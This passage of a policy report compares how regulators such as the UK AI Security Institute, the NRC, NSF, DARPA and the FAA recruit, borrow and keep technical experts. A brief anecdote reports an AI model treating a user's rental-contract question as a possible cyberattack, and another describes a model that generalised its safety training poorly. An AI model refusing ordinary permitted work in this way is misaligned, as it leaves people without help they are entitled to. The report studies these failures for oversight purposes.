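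AISI also offers working conditions that might attract researchers. Staff can test unreleased models from several companies, while researchers at a company mostly see their employer's. They have plenty of computing power, can publish, and do not have to make their research support a product. Working conditions for the Select Agent Program's inspectors were much worse in 2017, with long periods of travel and few chances to attend conferences. A good microbiologist who cares about biosafety might accept a lower salary to study how laboratories fail, but would be less likely to accept one to check vial inventories.

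Appeals to a sense of duty mainly attract recruits who already think the hazard is serious. This suits an agency that has to look for dangers, but companies may question the judgement of testers who joined the government because they were worried.

### Who came to AISI and who has left

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken on 23 researchers by February 2024, and its technical team had passed 30 by May 2024, according to its progress reports. That month it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. Two years later it reported more than 100 technical staff, although The Star put its total number of employees at roughly 100. Much of this growth coincided with the exemptions from open competition, but also with generous funding and rising public concern about AI, so it is hard to say how much the exemptions contributed.

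In mid-2026 AISI still listed three senior staff who had worked at AI companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving was the chief scientist. Chris Summerfield, a research director, came from the University of Oxford and had also worked at Google DeepMind.

By the end of the year Leung and Irving had both left those posts. Leung stepped back for personal reasons at the end of September and became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving left to help found Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep superintelligent AI under control. At least two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts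 and Jacob Pfau, also co-founded it, and more of the team followed. In October AISI was inviting expressions of interest in a research director's post.

Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded Oliver Ilott as director of AISI, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. By November 2026 AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Ilott stayed in government and now runs the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

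None of these people went to a frontier AI company. Tom Reed, who worked on testing models before their release, didn't either. He moved to a think tank and then to a podcast. This is weak evidence about the staff as a whole, because people who start a nonprofit or host a podcast announce it, while an engineer who returns to a company may not. Roughly two-thirds of the technical staff must also have joined after May 2024, so many of them will not yet have had to decide whether to stay.

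Losing part of a specialist team may hurt AISI more than losing individuals gradually. Researchers who work well together have an incentive to leave together, and a well-funded nonprofit can hire several at once. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that their recruiting may add to the shortage. AISI therefore has to compete for staff with other organisations that want to make AI safe, and its appeal to public duty gives it less of an advantage over them.

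### New powers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, was meant to help the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license a new generation of reactors. It lets the chairman appoint "exceptionally well-qualified" people directly, outside the normal civil service rules. The chairman can appoint up to 210 such people at a time, plus another 20 a year for terms of up to four years, and can set specialists' pay outside the federal scale, up to a little over $200,000. Recruits can receive a one-off bonus of up to $25,000, and existing staff can receive up to the same amount for exceptional performance, at most once every five years.

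The agency has used only a small part of this. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that in the first two years the NRC had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used direct hiring or flexible pay at all. The agency had expected to spend between $2.3 million and $5.5 million on recruits and higher pay under the Act, according to Exchange Monitor. Over roughly the same period, its staff shrank by about 500, or about one in six of the 2,885 people it employed in January 2025.

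NRC officials told GAO that they had first needed to finish a reorganisation and work out which skills the agency lacked. They planned to identify those skills with a new workforce planning tool, which the agency had delayed several times and now expected to complete by the end of 2026. Finding the gaps before filling them is sensible, and the IAEA's procedure also requires it, but specialists kept leaving in the meantime, and managers can tell without a planning tool when they have lost their only expert on a subject. GAO also found that the agency had no measures for judging whether the new powers worked.

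The reorganisation is only part of the explanation. A federal hiring freeze applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from January 2025 to January 2026, with exemptions for critical posts. The president had also ordered the agency to reorganise and cut staff, so for much of the period it had to shrink even though it had new powers to recruit. It chose to rely on voluntary departures rather than compulsory layoffs. In 2025 it offered every employee, including those in critical posts, the government's deferred resignation scheme, which put people on paid leave before they left. The NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*, a set of answers to senators, shows that 112 people accepted. Six of them were senior resident inspectors in a single region.

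The NRC also needed direct hiring less than Congress may have assumed. Robertson (2024), in *New Nuclear Requires New Hiring at the NRC*, points out that most of the agency's posts have been exempt from competitive federal hiring since Congress created it in 1974. When the government's personnel office refused it a separate direct-hire power in 2006, the NRC built its own version, and a 2023 audit found that staff and managers were confused about which rules applied. The NRC had underused its hiring freedom for fifty years, so the ADVANCE Act was unlikely to change its habits by giving it more. The agency's own version of direct hire probably explains why it told senators in 2025, when asked how it had used the Act, that it had made 27 hires with "direct hire authorities", while GAO found none under the Act.

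Full use of the hiring powers would have helped, but could not have replaced everyone who left. After four years the powers would cover at most 290 people at a time, and the NRC lost about 500 people in two years. Most of them retired voluntarily. The inspector general's audit had judged the agency good at keeping staff, but found that a third of them could already retire, twice the government average. The audit listed telework among the benefits that helped keep staff, and the agency began bringing them back to the office in 2025.

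The staff who left knew much of what recruits would have needed to learn. In the 16 months to April 2026, 510 permanent staff left and 59 joined, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). Jennifer Golder, who runs its personnel office, told the commissioners that many of those who left had served for a long time and had deep knowledge, and that the loss of senior leaders, some of them to industry, had created a "knowledge vacuum". Supervisors received toolkits for recording what departing staff knew. These can capture where the files are and why the agency made a particular decision, but they are much less useful for passing on an inspector's ability to sense that something is wrong at a plant.

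The best argument that the losses have done little harm is that the agency's reviews have become faster. It renewed the licence of the Robinson nuclear plant in record time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, credits AI with shortening its licensing reviews. If AI can do much of the reading, an agency may need fewer people to review each application.

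Faster reviews show that the agency can still process applications, but not that it would notice a serious mistake in one. Robinson is an old plant that the NRC has inspected for decades, so its renewal tested the remaining staff less than a new type of reactor would. The Act also gives the agency a reason to value speed, since its examples of performance that deserves a bonus include leading or contributing to a "timely and efficient licensing review". The chairman can reward other work, but the examples do not include finding a danger that delays approval. A tool that reads applications also cannot replace the resident inspectors who left.

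### The American and European AI bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has far less money than AISI. The Star put its 2026 funding at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual budget. That would pay only about 50 people at AISI's maximum salary, with nothing left for computing. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that its director, Chris Fall, had resigned, leaving it without a permanent head. CAISI is closer than AISI to most of the companies, which should help it recruit, but a researcher will hesitate to leave a secure, well-paid job for an agency whose priorities may change under its next director.

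Unlike AISI, the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models, so it needs specialists whose judgements will stand up in court if a company challenges them. EU staff rules normally require recruits to be citizens of a member state. Whatever the Office pays, this excludes most American researchers and, since Brexit, most British ones, who together must make up a large part of the pool that AISI draws on.

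### What laboratory alumni know, and what they assume

AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The Star. But AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to the companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Either way, people who have trained large models can fill in some of what the companies leave out.

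People hired from laboratories also remember what went wrong there. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving described working at DeepMind in about 2022 on a model called Sparrow. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After they trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write racist poems. Someone who had seen those poems would want to know how the next model behaved on tasks unlike those in its safety training, a concern that the results for factual questions alone would not have raised.

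Reed, who was interviewing him, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that better models should carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably. Irving agreed that they probably do, but thought the companies were relying on this too heavily. He had recently asked one of Anthropic's newest models about his rental contract, and it had treated the question as a possible cyberattack.

In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, Beth Barnes, a researcher Irving had hired, ran debates in which two people argued over the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with an argument so complicated that nobody, including themselves, could locate the flaw. The honest debater might suspect that something was wrong but could not say where. An official who reads a company's long argument that its model is safe is in much the same position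 as the judge. Someone who has watched these debates is less likely to accept an argument merely because no one can fault it.

An agency can teach its staff about both episodes, since Irving has described them publicly, but it cannot teach them about the many failures that nobody wrote down, or give them the habit of expecting such failures. Resolution similarly says that people acquire research judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship. But alumni's knowledge of a particular company goes out of date. When Reed asked how the leading companies shape their models' character, Irving described Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches in some detail but said he knew less about DeepMind's, although he had once led a team there.

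Recruits can also bring their former employer's assumptions without noticing. Suppose a microbiologist trained at a laboratory that always checked its irradiated anthrax after two days. As an inspector, they would be satisfied if other laboratories also waited two days. Someone from a laboratory that waited a week would be more likely to ask whether damaged spores need longer to recover. Similarly, a former AI company researcher might regard some deception in a new model as normal because every model they had worked on showed it. Conflict-of-interest rules will not catch this, because it involves no dishonesty.

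People who leave a company for government may well disagree with it, which offers some protection. Irving has doubted since his time at OpenAI that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. He recalls arguing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He also suspects that the companies' staff have grown more confident partly because the doubters have left. If he is right, an agency that recruits those doubters will get people who question their former employers' conclusions. They may still share those employers' ideas about which experiments are worth running, because they learned to do research there.

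Hiring from several companies would help if their researchers thought differently from one another. Irving and his co-founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that people who join intending to try something else can find it hard to resist more urgent work. On that view, recruits from three companies would bring less variety than one might expect. AISI also hires from universities and the intelligence agencies, where people are more likely to question the companies' habits, but few of those recruits will have trained a frontier model.

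## Borrowing experts: secondments, fixed-term posts and company engineers

Some researchers who would never leave a university or company for good will work for the government for two or three years. An agency can take them on secondment, so that they keep their old job and return to it, or give them a fixed-term post. It can also authorise a company's own specialists to check their employer's work on the agency's behalf, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with engineers at Boeing.

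### Who may lend staff to the US government

The main American law on secondment is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. According to GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), people on secondment under the Act normally stay on their home organisation's payroll, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. Assignments last up to two years, and the agency can extend them by two more. An agency supervisor directs the work. Federal ethics law treats people on secondment as agency employees, so it is a crime for them to take part in a decision that would directly affect their home organisation's finances.

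Officials at the four agencies GAO examined, which included the Defense and Energy departments, said that secondment was quicker and easier than hiring. They mostly arranged it through existing contacts, without advertising, which saves time but has the same weakness as AISI's hiring without open competition. Between 2016 and 2020 the agencies recorded 519 people coming in and only 41 going out, partly because managers felt they could not spare staff for years at a time. A federal employee who goes out on loan must afterwards stay in government for as long as the loan lasted, so the agencies would have benefited from the new experience.

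The Act does not let an agency borrow staff from an ordinary company. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal staffing policy, lists the eligible lenders in *Intergovernment Personnel Act* as state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and "other eligible organizations". According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, an organisation in that last category must prove that it is a nonprofit and that one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities.

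A regulator of pathogen laboratories can work within these limits, because many of the people who handle dangerous pathogens work at universities. CAISI, the American body that tests AI models, could borrow a computer scientist from a university or perhaps from a nonprofit that evaluates models, but not an engineer from Google or Anthropic. The Act requires only 90 days in a career post at the home organisation, though, so someone who left an AI company for a university in the spring could still be on loan to the government by the end of the summer.

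British departments can also borrow staff from companies. The Civil Service Commission's recruitment principles let them take a secondee for up to two years without open competition, and the secondee stays employed by the original employer. AISI could in principle borrow an engineer from a company whose models it tests. But the engineer would have to stand aside from work on that company's models, and competitors would be reluctant to let a rival's employee examine theirs before release. Because so few companies build frontier models, the engineer might have very little left to test.

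### The National Science Foundation's rotators

The best-documented use of the Act is at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of US federal funding for basic research at universities. NSF does not regulate research, but its programme officers have to judge proposals from people who know their specialties better than any official could. It has long filled many of these posts with working scientists on loan, whom it calls rotators. They made up roughly 30 per cent of programme officers in 2015, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015).

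Secondees are expensive. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) found that rotators under the Act made up about 12 per cent of the workforce over ten years and 17 per cent of staff costs. Because their universities set their salaries, NSF could pay them more than the federal scale allowed. In 2017, 63 of the 162 rotators earned more than the $187,000 maximum for senior federal executives, and their average salary was about $224,000. More than half of those 63 worked in computing or engineering. Secondment therefore lets an agency match a professor's pay, but it would not come close to matching a pay package at an AI company.

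From late 2016, NSF required the home institution to pay at least 10 per cent of a new rotator's salary and benefits, and 54 of the first 55 did. NASA had tried the same rule in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of the universities it worked with had no money for it. So many universities may have agreed to pay NSF's charge because their scientists return having seen how funding decisions are made. A laboratory that lent a scientist to its own regulator would gain similar insight into the regulator's decisions, and the public might object to that more strongly.

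The main benefit of rotators is their current knowledge. They may continue their own research, and NSF pays for up to 12 trips a year to their home institutions so that they can. This helps them keep their contributory expertise, which few permanent officials can do, but it takes time away from their agency work.

Rotators know much less about the agency. An early review by the NSF Office of Inspector General found that rotating executives generally lacked a working knowledge of the federal government's culture and management. One permanent programme director told GAO about a rotator who took an executive post without an experienced colleague alongside. The director said the post was hard to learn and the rotator's ignorance of NSF caused inefficiencies throughout the first year, which is half of a two-year loan. NSF usually avoids this problem by pairing a rotator with a permanent employee.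 In 2017, six of its seven scientific directorates had a rotator in charge and a career official as deputy.

It is unclear whether the arrangement leads to better decisions. GAO found in 2018 that NSF had not fully evaluated it, partly because rotators and permanent staff did the same work side by side. NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) suggested that rotators had made the workforce more diverse and deepened its links with institutions around the country. Those benefits are useful to a funder, but a regulator would want to know whether borrowed scientists notice dangers that permanent staff miss. Links with the institutions it inspects could help a regulator but also create conflicts of interest.

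### Conflicts of interest and authority over staff

Researchers who help to distribute research money will come across proposals from their colleagues, and sometimes their own. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017) tested the safeguards. NSF's computer system warned rotators who opened the file on a project they had once led, but they could click past the warning. The auditors asked three rotators to try this, and all of them got in, though they were visibly uncomfortable. One of them, who directed a division, could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal. NSF replied that the risk of rotators looking at their own files was too low to justify changing the system. The rotators' discomfort lends this some support, but the system would not have stopped anyone less scrupulous.

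The auditors also found that three rotators had applied for NSF grants in 2014 while still working at the agency. The rules forbade this unless the grant would continue earlier work. NSF funded two of the applications and awarded one of the grants, worth $783,506, on the day the rotator's posting ended. NSF's lawyers considered two of the three applications continuations, although neither mentioned an earlier project. An exception that depends on how applicants describe their own work is hard to enforce. A regulator would face the same difficulty if a borrowed scientist helped to approve a technique that the scientist's own laboratory hoped to use.

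A separate problem was that rotators supervised permanent staff. OPM stated in 2022 that borrowed staff could lead projects and assign work but could not rate, discipline or reward federal employees, but NSF did not change its practice. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that rotators held 27 of NSF's 279 supervisory posts in October 2024. These posts were concentrated near the top, so another 827 people, or 41 per cent of the workforce, worked under a rotator, either directly or further down the chain of command. OPM had told NSF directly in September 2024 that this was not allowed, yet NSF advertised two more supervisory posts to rotators before a government-wide hiring freeze stopped it.

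NSF has since moved rotators out of those posts. It also planned to cut the number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70, according to *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026). In May 2026, career officials headed seven of the eight directorates and the eighth post was vacant. All seven had been deputies, so they already knew the work. The supervision rule required NSF to change who managed its staff, but not to give up most of its rotators. That cut was part of a wider reduction in the workforce, and it is too early to tell how much current knowledge NSF has lost.

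### Fixed-term posts at DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military technology, normally takes on technical staff temporarily. Programme managers typically stay for three to five years, during which they propose a programme and choose the teams to fund. DARPA employs some managers directly for a fixed term and borrows others under the Act. GAO counted 33 people who joined DARPA on loan between 2016 and 2020. One ran an artificial intelligence programme that, according to DARPA officials, led to major innovations in voice recognition.

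The borrowed managers report to the directors or deputy directors of DARPA's technical offices, who give them feedback every week. DARPA capped the salaries it would reimburse at $181,500 in 2020, but exceeded the cap in two of the 11 agreements GAO reviewed because it feared losing the candidates. When the loan ends, a professor can return to a tenured post, whereas a manager DARPA employed directly has to find a new job, often in a university or a company.

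Fixed terms have advantages. Managers with three years to show a result have a reason to start quickly and little reason to keep a failing programme going to protect their careers at the agency. Their successors bring newer knowledge and no attachment to earlier ideas. People who would never become career officials can see the post as an interesting break from their usual work, much as AISI's staff speak of a tour of duty.

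But DARPA is a funder, and it can let a line of research end when its manager leaves. The NRC has to oversee a reactor for as long as it operates. Its officials need to know why the agency accepted an unusual repair fifteen years ago, and they must treat licensees consistently. A funder also wants people who will back an idea before the evidence is in, while a regulator needs people who will keep doubting a safety case after everyone else has accepted it. If DARPA backs a bad idea, it usually loses money, but a regulator that approves a bad procedure may expose people to a risk they never agreed to.

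Short-term posts suit a regulator better when the work has an end. An agency could hire a specialist for three years to design tests for a new class of AI model, or to write the requirements for a new method of killing spores, and leave permanent staff to apply them. The NRC could do the same for new reactors with the ADVANCE Act's four-year appointments, which it did not use in the Act's first two years.

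The end date of a fixed-term post creates a conflict of interest that is harder to manage than a secondee's. An agency knows from the first day which university a secondee will return to, and can keep that university's cases away from them. Someone on a fixed term may not know who their next employer will be. In the final year they could be looking for work at several of the organisations they oversee, and might want to avoid offending any of them. Rules on what former officials may do can also discourage recruits. Energy Department officials told GAO that candidates for secondment had sometimes turned down offers because of these rules.

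### Company engineers at Boeing

The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees carry out parts of the certification process under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Engineers in a special unit at Boeing examine designs and decide on the FAA's behalf whether they meet its rules. Boeing pays these engineers, promotes them and can dismiss them, while the FAA supervises their findings. Their posts have no end date, and they have no other employer to return to. Dutch biological safety officers are in a similar position, since laboratories employ them and the government accredits them.

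Using company engineers is attractive because they know the aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA does not have to compete with Boeing to hire them. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. It could not have checked every part of a new airliner, so it had to choose which parts to focus on.

It chose badly on the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

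Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed and to move the tail surface slightly. During flight testing in 2016, it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the surface about four times as far. By then the FAA had delegated approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Department of Transportation Inspector General's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

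Part of this was the FAA's own failure. The audit found that the agency and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models and that gaps in communication contributed to the problem. Better engineers in the right place would probably have helped, because someone who knew flight controls well would have wanted to know what MCAS would do if its sensor failed and how quickly an ordinary pilot would recognise the problem. An engineer didn't need secret information to ask either question. But the FAA had assigned the detailed work to Boeing's engineers, so its own staff had less reason to study the system closely enough to ask.

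Boeing also withheld information. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS by concealing its extension to low speeds from the group that decided how much training pilots would need. As a result, the manuals and training material did not mention the software. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud. Even an expert official may not discover a change that a company has hidden. But the deception was aimed at the group responsible for training, so it does not fully explain why the engineers responsible for the aircraft's safety understood so little about MCAS.

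Boeing's influence continued after the crashes, even though the FAA was watching the aircraft much more closely. After a 20-month investigation, the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, during the work to return the MAX to service. By then the FAA knew what the software did and what to test, so the problem was its lack of independence from Boeing.

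### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command, and sets penalties for hiding them. The FAA must now approve each engineer who joins a company's certification unit, and the company may not interfere with the engineer's work. The Act also restricts the FAA from delegating the certification of new safety-critical features until it has examined the assumptions behind them, such as how pilots will react.

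Both the disclosure rule, which deals with what Boeing hid, and the limits on delegation, which deal with what the FAA failed to study, depend on the agency having people who can understand what the company sends them. The Act authorised money to recruit such specialists, but in an audit two months later the inspector general made 14 recommendations and concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

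The FAA has shown that it can take back delegated work. In 2019 its own inspectors began issuing the final airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX, a job they had previously shared with Boeing's employees. The agency began returning some of this work to Boeing in September 2025. Checking finished aircraft is easier to take back than judging a new design, because judging a design would require engineers the agency may have stopped employing years before.

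### Choosing between them

| | Speed | Freshness of knowledge | Loyalty | What the agency still knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Quick where contacts exist | High, especially if the person keeps doing research | Divided between the agency and a known employer | Whatever a permanent colleague has learned |
| Fixed-term post | Depends on the agency's hiring powers | High at first, then declining | To the agency, but with a next employer to find | Records, and whatever permanent staff have learned |
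| Delegation | Immediate, once the scheme exists | Highest, because the person never leaves the work | Mainly to the company that pays them | Only what its own overseers understood |

A regulator choosing between these methods should probably give the last column the most weight, because a hazard usually remains after the person who examined it has left. Pairing is the cheapest protection against that departure. A permanent inspector who spends two years beside a borrowed microbiologist will learn much of the specialty's language and get some sense of where its experiments go wrong, which is how Collins and Evans think interactional expertise develops. The agency has to pay both people, and one as short of inspectors as the Select Agent Program was in 2017 would be tempted to send the two to different laboratories.

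An agency that delegates technical work to company engineers still needs able experts of its own, because they have to find faults in the work of people who know the product better than they do. These experts also get less practice than the engineers they supervise, so an agency that delegates most of its technical work should keep some difficult cases for its own staff, even when the company could do them faster.

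## Stationing inspectors on site: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's residents

The resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) watch the technical work at a plant every day, unlike officials who mainly supervise a company's engineers. Since the first residents arrived in 1978, the agency has changed its policy five times on how long an inspector should stay at one plant.

### From travelling inspectors to residents

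Before 1978 the agency's inspectors worked from five regional offices. Each inspector specialised in a subject such as fire protection or plant security and travelled from plant to plant to check it. Inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at plants because preparation, travel and paperwork took so much of it, according to a 1983 GAO audit, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. They spent much of that quarter reading records, which left little time for watching people work.

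Between June 1974 and October 1976 the agency tried having inspectors live near the plants. Two inspectors together covered four reactor sites, according to *Is It Working*, an early review of the programme. The staff concluded that this made better use of an inspector's time, and in April 1977 they compared five arrangements for use nationwide. Inspectors could stay in the regional offices, live near a group of plants, or work full-time at one plant. The agency could also keep someone at each plant, or in each control room, 24 hours a day.

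The staff recommended one full-time inspector per plant. Callan (1997) later told the commissioners, in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, that this option compared well on inspectors' competence, usefulness, flexibility and objectivity, and on the companies' motivation to behave well. Round-the-clock cover would also have needed more than four people per post, each working 40 hours a week, to fill all 168 hours.

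The commissioners agreed in June 1977, and in the summer of 1978 the first 20 inspectors moved from regional offices to plants. The agency aimed to have at least one at every site by 1981. By the end of 1982 it had residents at 82 sites, and the programme's annual cost had risen from $2.7 million to $11.4 million. Congress worried that one person might not know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, and that an inspector who saw the plant's staff every day might start to take their side.

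### What residents do and how they qualify

A resident might start the day by reading the operators' log in the control room, then watch a test of an emergency pump, inspect a repair, and check that the company has fixed a fault it recorded the month before. Residents also hear allegations from plant workers, make the agency's first assessment of any incident, and sometimes inspect at night or at weekends. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, which the commissioners requested in 2024 to compare the NRC with other agencies, counted 119 residents at 57 sites. In October 2013 there were about 148 at 67 nuclear facilities, according to NRC Office of the Inspector General (2014). Most of the fall is due to there being fewer sites, though the average also fell from 2.2 residents per site to 2.1.

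The agency answered Congress's first worry by making the resident a generalist who can call on specialists from the regional office. A resident who doubts a fire barrier needs to know only enough to see that a fire engineer should examine it. In Collins and Evans's terms, the job calls for interactional expertise in a dozen subjects. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the inspector general's 2014 audit found that residents generally had enough support to do their work, but felt that help from the regions and headquarters was sometimes inconsistent.

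New residents used to qualify largely through set courses and an oral board. A newer route, described in the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025), requires only a few courses, including a series on the relevant type of reactor. Trainees spend most of their time practising the job's tasks beside an experienced inspector, who marks each task "met standards" or "not ready yet". One of the first tasks is learning to record an allegation. After this training, the trainee's branch chief watches them do routine inspections and decides whether they can move to a plant, where they work as an apprentice.

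Apprentices finish their training by going before a board of at least three people, which their own supervisor may not chair. The board gives them problems 30 to 45 days ahead and questions them on those problems for two or three hours. Qualified residents take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years. The agency has a technical training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

This fits Collins's view of how people acquire expertise, but it means the programme depends on having enough senior inspectors with time to teach. The agency has recently been losing experienced staff quickly.

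### Rules on objectivity

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward the company. An inspector's objectivity can therefore be compromised by a quarrel with a plant manager as easily as by a friendship with one. Residents must disclose any existing relationship with plant employees or contractors, and the agency discourages them from attending social events where plant employees are present.

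In the programme's early years, conduct rules prohibited inspectors from going out to eat with a company's employees, even if they paid for themselves, but allowed them to accept a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection. When a regional inspector took free tickets to a show from a utility employee, the agency suspended him for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant.

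Most of the current policy is about supervision. Each manager should talk to the residents at each of their sites several times a week, visit one of those sites every quarter, and observe each inspector at work at least once a year if practicable. More senior managers should visit every site at least once every two years. They look at whether the inspector independently checks what the company says, whether the facts support the findings, and how plant staff respond to the inspector's questions. Each year the resident's manager records a judgement of the inspector's objectivity in the performance review.

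Residents must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. One resident told GAO in 1983 that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean, and someone who sees only one plant can't tell how clean is clean enough. In 2025 the agency rated itself red on its measure of whether residents were getting such varied experience. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes the rating to that autumn's government shutdown.

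Two parts of the policy may work against its purpose. Senior NRC managers visiting a plant are supposed to ask the company what it thinks of the agency's inspections. The managers must check any complaint before acting on it, but residents about to write an unwelcome finding know that the company will have a chance to talk to their superiors. The policy also forbids inspectors to track or chart minor problems, a rule the agency stressed in a 2005 revision. In 1983, residents had told GAO that after a couple of years the small faults they noted early on began to form patterns that led them to deeper problems. Residents can still remember small faults, but memory is less reliable than a chart, and the next resident will not have those memories.

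Companies can also influence NRC staff who are not stationed at plants. In August 2019 industry representatives met NRC managers and asked them to stop a series of experiments on high-energy electrical faults, which can start fires in plants. The representatives said they were worried about the test procedures. A manager agreed and ordered a halt the same day, according to NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The agency later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000.

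### Tour length from 1978 to 1998

The first residents could stay at a plant for up to three years. In 1981 the agency raised the limit to five years and put residents on a higher pay scale, because residents were leaving, inflation and mortgage rates were high, and federal allowances did not cover the full cost of moving. Managers also judged that no resident had lost objectivity so far and that posting a second resident to many sites would reduce the risk of that happening.

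The agency then asked Congress to let it pay more of its residents' moving costs. Congress refused and told it to study the problem. In April 1983 the agency reported that the average resident would lose about $7,700 by moving. It had still not forced anyone to move, because it feared that many would resign.

GAO thought the fear was justified. When the agency began ordering regional inspectors to plants, the share of reactor operations inspectors leaving each year rose from 3.5 to 17 per cent, and most of those who left had been ordered to move or expected to be. Training a replacement took 18 to 24 months. A resident who moved would need one to two years to learn the new plant, because American plants did not share a standard design. GAO recommended encouraging moves without requiring them, and relying more on other checks, such as monthly visits by supervisors, a new supervisor every three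 years and occasional two-week postings to other plants. In January 1984 the Commission dropped the fixed limit.

GAO's case on objectivity was weaker than its case on cost. GAO noted that the NRC had not found loss of objectivity to be a significant problem, but admitted that the NRC had limited ways of testing for it. Canada's regulator had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without forced moves and reported no suspected cases of lost objectivity, though it may not have looked hard for them. The 21 residents GAO interviewed were not a random sample, and they had a clear personal interest in avoiding moves that would require them to sell their houses.

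In 1988 managers brought back the five-year limit. They wanted to protect objectivity, get "a fresh and vigorous look" at each plant, and have experienced residents take their knowledge to the regional offices and headquarters. This was the only change that shortened tours, and the only one for which objectivity was a leading reason.

The seven-year limit on residents' tours began as a budget cut. In 1997 the commissioners approved a plan to save $1.75 million by suspending five-year moves for two years, and a footnote suggested treating the suspension as a pilot of longer tours. The agency began phasing in the seven-year limit case by case in fiscal year 1998 and kept it for more than 25 years.

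### How much a longer tour is worth

GAO estimates that a resident needs one to two years to learn a plant, so a rough way to compare the tour limits is by the share of the tour that remains after that. If learning takes two years, 60 per cent of a five-year tour remains.

| Longest tour | Share spent fully proficient, if learning takes two years | Share if learning takes one year |
|---|---|---|
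| 3 years | 33% | 67% |
| 5 years | 60% | 80% |
| 7 years | 71% | 86% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Each extension adds less than the one before. Going from three years to five adds between 13 and 27 percentage points, while going from seven to ten adds between 4 and 9. These figures count a resident who is still learning as contributing nothing. In practice such a resident contributes something, so the true gains are smaller at every step.

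They also leave out whatever objectivity a resident loses by staying longer, because nobody has measured it. Callan told the commissioners that the five-year policy appeared to have helped keep residents objective, but he offered no data. The agency could look for data in its own inspection reports. If new residents regularly reported old faults that their predecessors had overlooked for years, short tours would have considerable value. The comparison would need care, because newcomers also miss things that an experienced resident would catch.

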